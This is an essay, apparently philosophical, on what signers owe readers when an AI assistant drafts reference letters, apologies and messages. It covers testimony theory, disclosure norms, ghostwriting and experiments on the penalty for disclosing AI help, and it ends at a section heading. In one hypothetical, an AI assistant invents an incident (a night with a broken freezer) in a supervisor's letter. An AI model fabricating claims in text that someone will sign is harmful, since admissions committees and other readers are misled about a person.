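Four conditions follow from the view, and none of them concerns who typed the words.

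Under Moran's second tier, a signer has to know that the statement is true, or at least believe it on good grounds. There is a marginal exception, since Nickel thinks Serena could rightly assure Henrik of something she doesn't believe if she knows that it meets his standards. That would cover Stella, the creationist who teaches evolution from the textbook. It won't help a referee much, because she has no comparable source on her student to rely on.

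She also has to endorse each claim. On Hinchman's definition, the speaker tells the hearer *that something is so*, with an intention about that particular claim. A signature at the bottom of the page appears to cover everything above it, but the signer can't intend the committee to trust her on a sentence she doesn't know is there.

The statement has to be addressed to its recipient, which is easy for most signed documents because a letter names its reader. Henrik's leftovers show why this is more than a formality. An assistant can look up a doctoral programme faster than the supervisor can, and may describe its demands better, but the supervisor has to judge whether this student meets them.

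Finally, she has to remain answerable. If the committee rings in March to ask about the error in the dataset, she has to be able to say which dataset it was and how he found the error. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), a paper on AI in scholarship, uses the term "authorial warrant" for a related requirement. Under this requirement, when a machine's text shapes scientific claims, the author must be able to understand, justify and defend those claims, not just give the text final approval.

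### Four letters

Suppose first that the supervisor dictates her letter and an assistant types it. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024), in *Authorship and ChatGPT*, borrow an account of such cases from the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff. An executive may dictate a letter line by line, give only the substance ("tell them that there is a meeting tomorrow"), or leave the letter to a secretary who knows what the executive wants to say. On this account, the executive is the author in all three cases. The supervisor who dictates her letter meets all four conditions.

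If the assistant drafts the letter from her notes, and she checks it claim by claim, tones down a sentence that makes the dataset error sound graver than it was, and signs, she makes her own a text that started with no author. Van Woudenberg and colleagues give two examples. A snail's trail on a beach happens to read "I love you", but it means nothing until one's partner writes underneath, "Really! —Elizabeth". A card in a shop that reads "You're awesome" encourages nobody until a friend signs it and sends it. The signature turns a string of words into something a person has said. Likewise, if an assistant drafting an apology suggests "I was ashamed when I saw your face", and the signer reads it and finds it exactly true, they can give the assurance as fully as if they had thought of the sentence.

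The hard case is the letter the supervisor signs without reading. Suppose her notes were good, the assistant added nothing, and every fact in the letter is true. She knew it was a recommendation, so she has told the committee that she recommends the student. She hasn't told it that he ran the seminar, because she doesn't know whether the letter mentions the seminar, yet the committee can still hold her to every word. Schmitt notes a difference between promising and assuring that explains how both can be true. A careless promise binds the speaker as firmly as a careful one and gives the other person just as good a reason to rely on it, whereas a careless assurance gives a bad reason to believe, no matter how firmly it binds the speaker. The supervisor is therefore liable for what the letter says, but she hasn't taken the care that would make her word a good reason to believe it.

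In the last letter, the assistant invented the night with the broken freezer. On the assurance view, if the supervisor missed that sentence, she gave no assurance of it. This matches the speaker's sense of testimony in Lackey. The committee still has every right to complain.

| How the letter came about | Evidential view | Assurance view |
|---|---|---|
| Dictated and signed | Strong on facts, and the manner is mostly hers | Full assurance |
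| Drafted from her notes, checked and signed | Strong on facts, weak on manner | Full assurance |
| Drafted from her notes, signed unread, all facts true | As good as her notes and the assistant's usual accuracy | She is answerable for the letter but hasn't told the committee the facts in it |
| Signed with the invented incident | Incident worthless, other claims weaker | No assurance of the incident if she missed it, a lie if she noticed it |

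The two views differ on the checked draft because the evidential view also counts what the supervisor's own wording would have unintentionally revealed. On the assurance view, those clues were never part of her testimony, so without them the committee loses some evidence but still has her word.

The two views disagree more sharply about the letter signed unread. An evidentialist will see nothing wrong with a letter that is true and came by a reliable route from someone who knew the facts. This seems right about the facts themselves. The committee can learn from the letter that the student ran the seminar, much as Stella's pupils learn about evolution. But the signer's notes held three facts and no assessment. If the letter also calls him one of the most gifted students in the department, the committee will probably pay particular attention to that sentence. On both views the sentence is worth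 nothing, because it is not based on anyone's knowledge of him and the signer has not endorsed it.

People sometimes sign a whole letter because they trust the secretary who drafted it. If the letter is challenged, they can refer the challenge to the secretary, who can explain where a sentence came from and can be at fault for it. Someone might similarly defend the supervisor by saying that she assured the committee of the whole letter because her AI assistant had never let her down, but she can't refer a challenge to the assistant. Most philosophers who have written on the question deny that an AI system can give an assurance at all. Van Woudenberg and colleagues rely on William Alston's account, on which a speaker asserts something only by taking responsibility for it, and so becoming open to blame if it is false. ChatGPT can produce the sentence "I promise to help you paint your house",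 but this doesn't oblige anyone to help. Some of their supporting arguments are now weaker, such as the claim that ChatGPT is right only by luck because truth was not a design principle, and they allow that some future system might be able to make assertions. The argument from responsibility has held up better, since it depends on whether anyone can hold the system to account and not on how often it is right. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller take a milder view. They call the statements of machines "quasi-testimony", which people may rely on much as they rely on testimony, but which doesn't come from a person with moral standing. On either account, the signer is responsible for the letter, and nobody else gives the assurance if she doesn't.

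### Does the thought behind the text matter?

The most uncompromising statement of this idea comes from outside academic philosophy, in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by the user TsviBT on the forum LessWrong. TsviBT argues that how a reader should interpret a text, and how the reader can then engage with the person who published it, depend on the process that produced it. This contradicts the view that a reader who sees only the text should react in the same way whenever two people reach the same text by different routes. In the language of probability, that view holds that the text "screens off" the thinking behind it, so that once the reader has the text, the thinking adds nothing.

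Much of the essay is about how readers check testimony. They track who has been right about what and discount those who have been wrong, ask follow-up questions as in a cross-examination, and trace claims to their source. If David thinks badly of Alice because Carol and Bob have both spoken against her, it matters a good deal whether they each got it from Eve. TsviBT argues that none of these checks work on text from a language model because it is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". Even if language models turned out to have minds, the text still wouldn't be *your* testimony.

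This goes further than the assurance view requires, because on that view a signer can make the text her testimony by checking it and standing behind it. TsviBT argues against doing so. If a draft contains surprising claims that you haven't investigated, you don't know enough to publish it. If you have investigated them, you could write something better yourself. If nothing in it is surprising, there is no reason to publish it. This is good advice for someone posting essays on a forum, but it fails for the supervisor who writes in halting English, because she has known her student's work for two years and still can't write something better. TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens the more a person changes the draft, which brings the essay closer to the assurance view than its title suggests.

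Several commenters thought the essay claimed too much about machines. TsviBT had written that no mind behind the text is carrying out investigations or correcting itself. One commenter replied that GPT-5, given a hard enough scientific task, did lay out its steps and correct its own mistakes, and failed only to learn from the exchange afterwards. The commenter had the stronger case in 2025, and today's research agents leave no doubt about it. TsviBT answered that the investigation that matters is the kind that ends in new concepts. The argument about testimony depends little on this dispute. Another commenter pointed out that passing off a machine's words as one's own is bad manners whatever one believes about machine minds, since the person takes responsibility for words they may not have read closely. Nearly the same would apply to using a human ghostwriter, but ghostwriters were expensive,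 so it had never been a problem.

The most useful reply compares two imaginary posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture, which holds that repeatedly applying a certain simple rule to any positive whole number always leads to 1. The other is a collection of first-person accounts of human rights abuses, gathered from Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If a language model had produced both, the number would keep its value because anyone could verify it, but the veterans' accounts would be worth nothing. The commenter adds that this is true whether or not readers can tell that a model wrote them.

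So the thought behind a text adds no further evidence only where the reader can check everything that matters from the text alone. The merits reply to Schwitzgebel also holds only in those cases. A reader can check part of what matters in a reference this way, but almost nothing that matters in a letter of apology.

The same commenter applied this test to a real LessWrong post, which its author had generated with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and then edited substantially. The post included a remark about how much time the author had spent online, unsupervised, as a teenager. If the model had made that up, the remark would have been false testimony about his childhood. The author then published the draft he had written before using the model, and it contained the remark word for word. This showed that the remark was his own, though the commenter still found it hard to say whether the post as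 a whole counted as "generated". The assurance view doesn't require an answer to that question, because what matters is whether the author knows and endorses each first-person claim.

### Vouching for work one didn't write

Scientists already accept that people can stand behind words that others wrote. Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Authorship without writing* that in many fields the senior author of a paper guides the project, determines its scope and vouches for its integrity, and may not write a word. They argue that a researcher who has a language model draft a whole paper can, under specific conditions, be in the same position. They conclude that journals should either accept this as authorship or fundamentally revise the criteria that senior authors now meet. In the conference talk *Doing ethics with AI*, Earp (2025), one of the paper's four authors, describes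 the model as a "junior author" beside a human who takes responsibility for the text.

The analogy shows that a signer need not have composed the sentences, and this holds for references too. The requirement to direct the work also carries over. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes that researchers who delegate writing should set its aims and assumptions, and keep the practical ability to correct or reject the result. For a referee, directing the work mainly means choosing what to say about the student. *When disclosure rules are not enough* separates routine delegation, such as language editing, from delegation that affects an author's judgement, and a single task can involve both. A referee who asks an assistant to tidy up her account of three achievements is delegating routine work. But if she gives it the student's CV and asks for his three best achievements, the assistant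 has done part of the assessment, and she ought to choose again for herself before she signs.

*Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* also requires the checking to suit the claim, and this applies to references too. A researcher can rerun a calculation or look up a citation, and a referee can check dates and datasets in the same way. But to check "he takes criticism well", she has only her memory of him taking criticism. If she can't recall an occasion, she should cut the sentence.

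The analogy fails because a paper sets out methods and results that other people can test, so it doesn't rest entirely on the senior author's word. The senior author also has colleagues who ran the experiments and can answer for them. A referee's assessment has no methods or results to test, and if an AI assistant wrote the draft, she has no junior colleague to ask. Senior authors can vouch for work they know mostly through other people, but Paterson's account of vouching rules this out for a referee, who has to speak from her own dealings with the person.

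A head of department who barely knows a student can still write an honest reference letter for him. She can ask the postdoctoral researcher who worked with him every day, and write that this colleague, whom she names, found him careful and quick. An AI assistant can draft that letter as well as any other. The head vouches that she has reported the colleague accurately and that the colleague's judgement is sound, and a committee that doubts the assessment of the student can call the colleague.

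## Does hiding the help break trust?

Suppose the assistant drafts the letter from the supervisor's notes, and she checks it, signs it and sends it without mentioning the assistant. The committee admits the student, who does well. A year later, a committee member learns from her that a machine wrote the letter that had impressed them. Nothing the letter claimed was false, so if he has a complaint, it is that she let him believe something untrue about how it was written.

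At least some people mind the secrecy more than the AI help itself. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), a paper on AI in romantic messages, quotes an online thread about a wife who found that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card and apology he gave her over several months. The top commenter wrote, "It's the lying about it that would be the dealbreaker for me." Another woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but came to see it as a sign that "he cared". Some couples had never hidden their use of it from each other. Forum posts can't show how common each reaction is.

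### What a referee conveys without stating it

Moran borrowed the contrast between a photograph and a drawing from Paul Grice, who also explained how people communicate things they don't state. In an example from *Logic and Conversation* (Grice 1975), a teacher writes a reference for a pupil, Mr X, who has applied for a philosophy job. The teacher writes only that Mr X has excellent English and has come to tutorials regularly. Both statements may be true, but the reader concludes that Mr X is no good at philosophy.

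Grice starts from the expectation that people in a conversation will make contributions that suit its shared purpose. Among other things, they should give as much information as that purpose requires, assert only what they have adequate evidence for, and be relevant and clear. The reader of the letter reasons from these expectations. The teacher chose to write, so he must be willing to cooperate. He taught the pupil, so he must know more than he wrote, and he knows that the reader wants more. He must therefore wish to convey something he is reluctant to put on paper, and the only thing that fits is a low opinion of Mr X's ability in philosophy. Grice calls a conclusion conveyed in this way an implicature. Because it comes from the teacher's choice to say only this, it can be false even if every sentence in the letter is true.

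An AI assistant can spoil this reasoning in two ways. If the teacher types in the two compliments as a warning and the assistant turns them into a page about the pupil's intellectual curiosity, the reader misses the warning. Alternatively, a busy teacher who thinks highly of Mr X might type in the first two facts that come to mind and get back a letter that adds nothing to them. The reader then infers a damning judgement that the teacher never made. A reader who knew about the assistant would have been less quick to draw that conclusion, so here the teacher's silence about it hurts the pupil.

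Praise works a little differently, because few referees who wrote a long, warm letter intended readers to infer the effort behind it. That effort is closer to Grice's photograph, which is evidence whether or not anyone meant it to be, than to an implicature. When an assistant drafts the letter, length is no longer good evidence of effort, and warmth may reflect the assistant's habits as much as the referee's regard. Detail still suggests that the referee knows the student, but only if the referee supplied it.

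Extra length can even count against a letter. Grice remarks that hearers may look for a particular point in superfluous information, and may doubt that a speaker who volunteers too much is as certain as he claims. A committee that reads fifty effusive pages may come to see effusiveness as padding.

The teacher in Grice's example withholds information openly and expects the reader to notice. Grice contrasts this with a speaker who quietly breaks a conversational expectation and is therefore liable to mislead. A supervisor who doesn't mention her AI assistant may be doing the same. But she is only expected to give as much information as the purpose requires, which doesn't include details such as which keyboard she used.

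### When silence is misleading

Silence about AI help misleads if and only if the recipient reasonably assumes that the signer had no such help, and would rely less on the statement if told.

American advertising rules use a very similar test of what is material. The Federal Trade Commission (2025), the national consumer-protection agency, tells people who endorse a product to disclose a connection with its seller if the connection might affect the weight or credibility of the endorsement and the audience doesn't reasonably expect it. A film star who praises a food in a commercial needn't mention the fee, because viewers expect one. A tennis player who praises an eye clinic on a talk show must disclose being paid by the clinic, because viewers might not realise it. These rules concern money and other ties to the seller and don't directly cover AI drafting, but the same reasoning applies.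 Endorsers must disclose a material connection even when only a "significant minority" of the audience doesn't expect it. By that standard, the supervisor couldn't excuse herself by saying that most of the committee would have guessed.

A corrected spelling mistake meets neither condition. Readers assume people use spellcheckers, and hardly any would think less of a reference for it. The exception is a recipient who uses the letter to judge the signer's command of the language.

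When a supervisor has AI draft a reference from notes, whether hiding the help breaks trust depends on what the letter relies on. In the worked example where half of referees use AI, a committee that learns a warm letter was AI-drafted should lower its estimate of the probability that the candidate is strong from 43% to 36%. The drafting therefore matters if the committee assumed the supervisor wrote the letter herself. But if the letter relies on a named dataset and an error anyone can look up, learning who phrased it should change the committee's view little. The supervisor has more to disclose when her letter depends on eloquence, and more still if the AI worked from the student's CV, because the committee assumes that she at least chose what to praise.

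A character reference usually contains fewer facts to check. Suppose a neighbour uses an AI assistant to write to a court about a man awaiting sentence. The judge probably expects an ordinary person's plain letter and takes its phrasing as a sign of how well she knows the man. If she dictated a story about how he drove her mother to hospital every week for a winter, the assistant's tidying doesn't make the story weaker evidence. But the judge would give "a pillar of the community" less weight on learning that the assistant supplied the phrase. By not disclosing the assistant's help, she misleads the judge much more about the praise than about the driving.

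An apology meets both conditions most clearly. The recipient assumes that the signer chose the words, and wants to use them to judge the signer's character. According to *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), people treat messages labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. Courts have faced this problem too, for example when AI-drafted apology letters came up in a case in Christchurch, New Zealand.

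A signer who discloses AI help can still mislead. The Federal Trade Commission gives the example of a reviewer who admits getting a 99-cent app for free but omits the $50 that came with it. The admission implies that the reviewer received nothing else. A supervisor who writes that she "used AI to check the grammar" of a letter the AI composed misleads in the same way. She has to tell the committee enough to judge how much the help matters, though she needn't describe every step. Disclosure also can't fix some faults. A website that sells places in its product rankings can't fix the problem by announcing that it takes payments, because the payments still decide the rankings. Likewise, a line about AI at the foot of the supervisor's letter wouldn't excuse the freezer incident.

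### Ghostwriting and the signature

People who see nothing wrong with hiding the help point out that signers have long used other people's words. Anderson's *If using ChatGPT is cheating, what about ghostwriting?* traces the word "ghostwriting" to a 1908 Nebraska newspaper, which described an anonymous writer who earned $5,000 for helping a society woman with a book. The client adopts the text as her own, and the ghostwriter may appear in the acknowledgements as a friend or consultant. Defenders of this practice argue that the signature shows who answers for the contents, and that the drafting is a private matter, as it is for senior scientists who vouch for papers they didn't write.

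Advertising rules support the defence up to a point. Under the Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), an advertiser may reword an endorsement as long as the new wording doesn't distort the endorser's opinion. An actor who reads a script calling an exercise machine the best they have ever tried is still endorsing it, and the opinion has to be honest. But the advertiser can't reword a message that it presents as the endorser's exact words, for instance by putting it in quotation marks. Many readers would assume that a signed personal letter is also in the signer's exact words.

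Ghostwriting is also less widely accepted than the defence suggests. Anderson cites a 1953 article according to which scholars of the time could use "forgery" and "ghostwriting" interchangeably. When the actress Millie Bobby Brown published a novel written with a ghostwriter in 2023, one reader told her she should be ashamed. Ghostwriting seems most innocent where everyone knows about it, as with celebrity memoirs. This is the expectation condition again, so the innocence of ghostwritten memoirs doesn't extend to letters whose readers don't expect ghostwriting.

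A signature doesn't always settle who is responsible, either. Kristi Noem, the former Secretary of Homeland Security, blamed her ghostwriter for a passage in her memoir indicating that she had met the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. A supervisor can't blame an AI in this way, so her signature matters more when AI wrote the draft. But being responsible for a letter doesn't entitle her to mislead people about it. Anderson also describes a sculptor who went to court in the late nineteenth century to rebut a claim that an assistant had made his sculptures. The judge thought an artist could honestly use some mechanical help, but only up to a point, and had the sculptor model a bust on the spot. A committee can test a supervisor in a similar way by phoning her and asking her to talk about the student for ten minutes.

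The main argument against hiding AI help is that a committee will only think of phoning the referee if it has some reason to. A committee that knows how letters are written might ask for checkable incidents, phone more referees or give less weight to style. It can't consent to a change it doesn't know about, or protect itself against one. Its members may know in general that referees use AI, but this only lets them discount every letter equally.

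Readers can't solve this by assuming that authors who don't mention AI didn't use it. A commenter on Daily Nous cites a study by He and Bu, which found that only 76 of some 75,000 papers published after the major publishers had announced AI policies disclosed AI help. The commenter blames readers' prejudice against such help. That may well explain why authors keep quiet, and it makes any single author's silence more forgivable, but it doesn't help readers tell who used AI.

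In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT would rather have the prompt than the text a model makes from it. This is a useful suggestion for references. The supervisor could attach her three notes to the finished letter so the committee could see what came from her. The committee would also see that the freezer incident didn't, because it isn't in the notes.

### If everyone comes to expect AI help

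Expectations are changing, and the duty to disclose changes with them, as the worked example shows. The table gives the chance that a candidate with a warm letter is strong, for a committee that knows how many referees use AI.

| Share of referees using AI | Committee told nothing about this letter | Told that AI drafted it | Told, truthfully, that the referee wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 57% | 36% | 63% |
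| Half | 43% | 36% | 63% |
| Nine in ten | 37% | 36% | 63% |

A supervisor who hides her use of AI gains her student 21 points when few referees use it, but only one point when nearly all do. In the second case, her silence hardly misleads anyone, so the duty to disclose AI drafting fades if everyone comes to expect it. The committee is no better off, because it is no longer deceived about the letters only because it no longer learns much from them.

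By then, the referee who still writes her own letters is the one with a reason to say so. If the committee believed her, its estimate would rise from 37% to 63%. But a referee whose assistant drafted her letter could make the same claim. She would then be lying, which she would not be if she said nothing about how the letter was written.

Readers may also come to expect some kinds of help but not others. A committee may assume that assistants turn notes into paragraphs without expecting them to make up incidents or choose what the referee admires in a student. Referees would still have a duty to disclose those kinds of help.

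People can also predict that someone will do something without accepting it. The wife who found out about the cards will probably suspect the next one, but her suspicion doesn't give her husband permission to do it again. Similarly, an applicant can't defend breaking a school's ban on AI by pointing out that the school knew many applicants would break it. "Reasonably assumes" in the test therefore has to cover what recipients are entitled to assume as well as what they expect.

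### Apologies and who performs them

Disclosure doesn't always satisfy people. In February 2023, after a fatal shooting at Michigan State University, Vanderbilt University sent its students an email about taking care of one another, with a note in tiny type that the text was "paraphrased from OpenAI's ChatGPT". Students objected at once, and the university apologised. The small print was a poor way to disclose the use of ChatGPT, but one student objected to the use itself, writing that there was a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write a message about community.

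Weirich (2023), in *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*, argues that the university's sympathy email would have been just as disappointing if a hired freelancer had written it instead of a machine. So would an apology that a mother writes for her teenager. Even a love letter loses something if its author wrote it for a previous partner. Finding the words is part of thanking or consoling someone, and in all these cases nobody did that for the recipient. But Weirich allows exceptions, since someone who can't express what the other person deserves to hear may seek help out of care for them.

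*Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI* (Battisti, 2025) centres on a couple, Jamie and Kia, who are quarrelling by text message. Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reviews the replies it suggests and sends them. The replies express exactly what Jamie means, better than Jamie could have put it, and the quarrel ends. Many people will feel that Jamie has still done something wrong. Battisti considers three explanations and finds each incomplete. The first is that Jamie hid the help, but Kia might be unhappy even if Jamie had been open about it. The second is that Jamie made little effort, but some people apologise well with hardly any. The third is that Jamie lacks commitment, but a person who worries about being clumsy with words might turn to ChatGPT out of concern for Kia.

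Battisti's own explanation is that Jamie fails a standard of "second-person authenticity", meaning authenticity that the other person in the relationship can recognise. An action meets the standard if the person does the thinking and feeling needed to produce it, and if it fits the character they have shown in the relationship. Even if Jamie gave ChatGPT years of old messages to imitate, and the apology sounded just like Jamie, it would still fail because Jamie wouldn't have worked out what to say.

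Battisti distinguishes outcome-based duties between partners, which someone else can fulfil, from authenticity-based duties, which a partner must fulfil personally. Someone who has promised to mow the lawn and does it badly can pay a gardener, and the partner gets a better lawn. But someone whose partner has just lost her sister can't send a psychologist to console her, however skilled, because she wants comfort from the person she lives with. Battisti counts apologising as an authenticity-based duty. Using ChatGPT to correct an apology's grammar, or to translate it for a couple without a common language, does no harm. Nor does talking the quarrel over with ChatGPT beforehand, if it only helps the person apologising work out what they feel. Battisti accepts that a friend who dictates the apology raises the same problem as ChatGPT does, but friends are sometimes busy or unwilling, while ChatGPT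 is always available.

Lavazza (2025), in *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us*, replies that reflective co-authorship with AI can support a relationship. As Battisti reports it, Lavazza imagines a more careful Jamie, who keeps refining the prompt and edits the answers until the message is right. This Jamie has recognised a limitation and found words that Jamie could not have found alone. Lavazza also appeals to Kant, for whom an act has moral worth because the agent recognises it as a duty, whether or not it comes naturally. So a Jamie who turns to ChatGPT because an apology is owed may deserve credit.

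Battisti (2025) answers in *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity* that the careful Jamie does think and feel, but Kia can't judge whether the apology is authentic because she can't tell which parts are Jamie's. Only proofreading help avoids this problem, such as fixing typos or pointing out a phrase Kia might misread. Against the Kantian argument, Battisti replies that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do, so Jamie owes Kia only the clumsier apology Jamie can manage alone. This seems true but irrelevant, because an act can be commendable without being required.

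Battisti's one substantial concession is that Kia may postpone her verdict. She can wait to see whether Jamie learns to handle the next quarrel better, and meanwhile take the use of ChatGPT as a sign of commitment, provided Jamie has been open about it. This brings back disclosure, which the original paper found insufficient to explain the wrong. Kia also has trouble telling whose words are whose partly because she lacks information, and Jamie could help by showing her the prompts and edits. Lavazza is probably right that a co-written message can be a real apology, and Battisti is probably right that Kia can't know it is one unless Jamie tells her how it was written. Battisti's own practice is a fair model. Both papers include a note that the author, a non-native speaker of English, used ChatGPT for language support, and that the ideas, sentences and arguments are the author's own.

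A reference is mostly like the lawn. The committee wants an accurate picture of the student, so it gains if an assistant helps the supervisor give a more accurate one. She can't delegate her judgement of him or her willingness to answer for it, but she can delegate much of the prose. If she discloses this, the committee can discount the style and question her about the rest, and it has no remaining grounds for complaint. Disclosure helps Kia less. If Jamie admits that ChatGPT wrote the apology, Kia is no longer deceived, but she still hasn't had an apology that Jamie worked out for her. If Jamie hides it and she finds out, she has the deception to forgive as well.

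## Experiments on disclosure, silence and discovery

In the worked example, a committee that learned of AI drafting lowered its estimate by exactly as much as the figures justified. Real readers may react more strongly, or may not think about AI at all. Researchers have tested this by giving people a message, varying what they learn about how the sender wrote it, and asking what they think of the sender. No such experiment seems to exist for reference letters. The nearest ones use job applications, work emails, apologies and letters of thanks, none of which involve one person vouching for another.

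### What disclosure costs

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, ran the largest set, thirteen experiments on people and firms that either disclosed using AI or did not. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed it. This loss of trust or credit after admitting to AI use is the disclosure penalty. The University of Arizona's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire* reports that the experiments had more than 5,000 participants in total. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI, investors' trust in firms fell by 18% when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20% when the designers disclosed it. These are falls in ratings, so the 20% fall doesn't mean that clients thought a designer 20% less likely to do good work.

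The penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and even when the wording was gentler, such as a note that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed it. Participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate imposed a smaller penalty. EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, in which the two researchers summarise their work, reports that hiring managers and legal analysts reacted like everyone else, and that application letters were among the texts penalised.

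Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, found a much larger effect. They showed each of 647 American adults one email from someone called Alex, which was a thank-you to a friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter for a data analyst job, or feedback on a colleague's project. ChatGPT had drafted all four. They told one group that Alex had written every word, and another that a chatbot had generated the whole message and Alex had changed nothing. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits. The average standardised score was 0.39 in the first group and −0.94 in the second. The effect size, *d*, was 1.69 standard deviations, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

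Part of that gap is justified. The ten traits included being skilled, creative and diligent, and someone who sends a chatbot's text unaltered hasn't shown any of these by sending it. Alex had also used AI in the most extreme way, much like the supervisor who signs her letter unread.

Participants risk nothing when they give a rating, so results with money at stake are stronger evidence. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues gave people fundraising letters written by AI or by a human, some of which the other had edited. When participants heard nothing about AI, all the versions increased donations by similar amounts. When they learned that AI was involved, the increase disappeared, even if AI had only edited a human's letter. A fundraising letter works mostly by moving its reader, so it is closer to an apology than to a report of an error in a named dataset.

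### Readers who hear nothing about AI

Zhu and Molnar gave a third group the email with no information about how Alex had written it. These participants rated Alex at 0.43, statistically the same as those who knew that Alex had written every word. They seem not to have considered whether Alex had used AI.

A fourth group learned only that the message might be Alex's own or might be entirely a chatbot's. Its average was 0.13. If people in this position mix the two known cases according to how likely they think each is, the probability they gave to AI follows from the averages:

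(0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.19

They reacted as if there were a 19% chance that AI had written the message. For the cover letter alone, the figure was 14%.

Zhu and Molnar call the impressions of both these groups overly positive, because 46% of their participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. This is fair for the group that heard nothing, but less convincing for the group that knew AI was possible, because 46% is a share of people, not messages. On average, participants had used a chatbot this way on 2.25 of the fourteen days (16%), and presumably not for every message they sent on those days. By that standard, 19% is a reasonable guess. The risk didn't occur to people until somebody mentioned it, but they could then estimate it fairly well.

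The two researchers repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 new participants and different messages, including texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. Dolan's *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (2026) reports that the results were the same, and that people who often sent AI-written messages were no more suspicious of other people's. Similarly, PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that, in games with payouts, players who weren't sure whether they faced a human or a machine behaved just as they did with a human. They also let a machine decide for them about 40% of the time, and did so more readily when the other player wouldn't find out.

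This changes the worked example, where the committee discounted every warm letter because it knew how many referees used AI. A committee that behaved like Zhu and Molnar's participants would assume each referee had written their own warm letter, and would put the chance that the candidate was strong at 63%. Honest writers would then lose nothing when others hid their use of AI. But a referee who hid it would give her student a 27-point advantage over the student of a referee who disclosed it, and this advantage would not shrink as AI use spread. The harm would fall on the committee, which would admit ordinary candidates it mistook for strong ones.

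Admissions committees may be warier than that. Molnar told Dolan that university teachers' vigilance about AI can turn into "full-on paranoia", and is now testing whether high stakes, such as those in hiring, make people suspicious. The first experiment dates from November 2024 and the second from mid-2025, so ordinary readers may have grown warier since.

Telling readers that a human wrote a text should do little good if they already assume so. Long, Oyewole and colleagues tested this in December 2024 in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, with 1,500 American adults. Each saw four social media posts on health from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some saw posts with a badge saying that AI had generated or edited them, some saw a badge saying that AI was not used, and the rest saw no badge. Participants found the posts with the denial slightly more credible than those without a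 badge, but the difference was not statistically significant. A negative declaration, a signed statement that AI was not used, may therefore do little for a referee until her readers have begun to suspect AI.

### How much help, and with what

Most of these experiments compare no AI use with heavy use. *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, by Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, adds a middle case that is closer to how a careful referee would use AI. The 547 participants read a short text in favour of remote work, presented as either a work email or a social media post by someone called JT. They then learned how JT had produced it and rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

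| What participants learned | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT wrote it without AI | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT wrote part of it and used AI to refine and present their thoughts | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI wrote all of it, with no oversight by JT | 4.11 | 4.15 |

For the work email, the difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant, while the text that JT hadn't overseen scored well over a point lower. When forming their own opinion, participants were about as willing to use the assisted email as the unassisted one. The assurance view draws roughly the same line, between a draft the signer has made her own and one she signs unread. The researchers had excluded participants who misremembered who wrote the text, and who were far more common in the two AI groups, but the results held when everyone was included.

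Other experiments found no such tolerance. Schilke and Reimann's gentler disclosures still lowered trust, and in the CDC experiment a badge saying that AI had "edited" a post did as much damage as one saying that AI had "generated" it. The wording may explain some of this. Long and colleagues cite earlier work by Altay and Gilardi on news headlines. Readers in that work took an AI label to mean that a machine had done everything, and the penalty disappeared once they learned how limited its role was. JT's readers knew that the thoughts were JT's own, whereas readers of a one-verb badge have to guess. So a supervisor who writes that an AI assistant drafted the letter from her notes, and that she checked every claim, can probably expect a smaller penalty than one who writes only that she used AI, though she may still face one.

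People also seem not to foresee their own reactions. Sahebi and colleagues asked participants how important it is for others to disclose AI help with writing, and the average answer was 5.40 out of 7. On average, participants expected a disclosure to have little effect on their view of a text (4.17, where 4 meant no effect).

The purpose of the text also matters. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 Japanese readers rate the writers of six kinds of text, from encyclopedia entries to letters to friends. The researchers then told the readers that AI had generated or edited between 0 and 100 percent of the text, highlighted those sentences, and had them rate the writer again. In fact, AI had written all the texts, and the researchers had picked the percentages and the sentences at random.

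Ratings fell further as the supposed percentage of AI writing rose. Letters meant to keep up a relationship, such as a letter of thanks or encouragement for a friend in hospital, did worst. Their writers lost about 2 points more in trustworthiness and 3 points more in caring than writers of purely descriptive texts, but nearly 2 points less in competence. Each score was the sum of six seven-point items. Readers seem to have thought that a friend who used AI for such a letter was cold rather than incapable. One reader wrote of an apology that was supposedly one-tenth AI, "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere."

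Even so, the most common kind of comment in the study (183 of 929) was that the use of AI was appropriate or made no difference. Most of these comments were about texts with less than half attributed to AI. Readers who knew more about AI were also more tolerant, although Schilke and Reimann found that familiarity with AI made no difference. Nakano and colleagues asked the same people the same questions before and after a revelation, which may have encouraged them to change their answers.

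### Why trust falls, and whether it should

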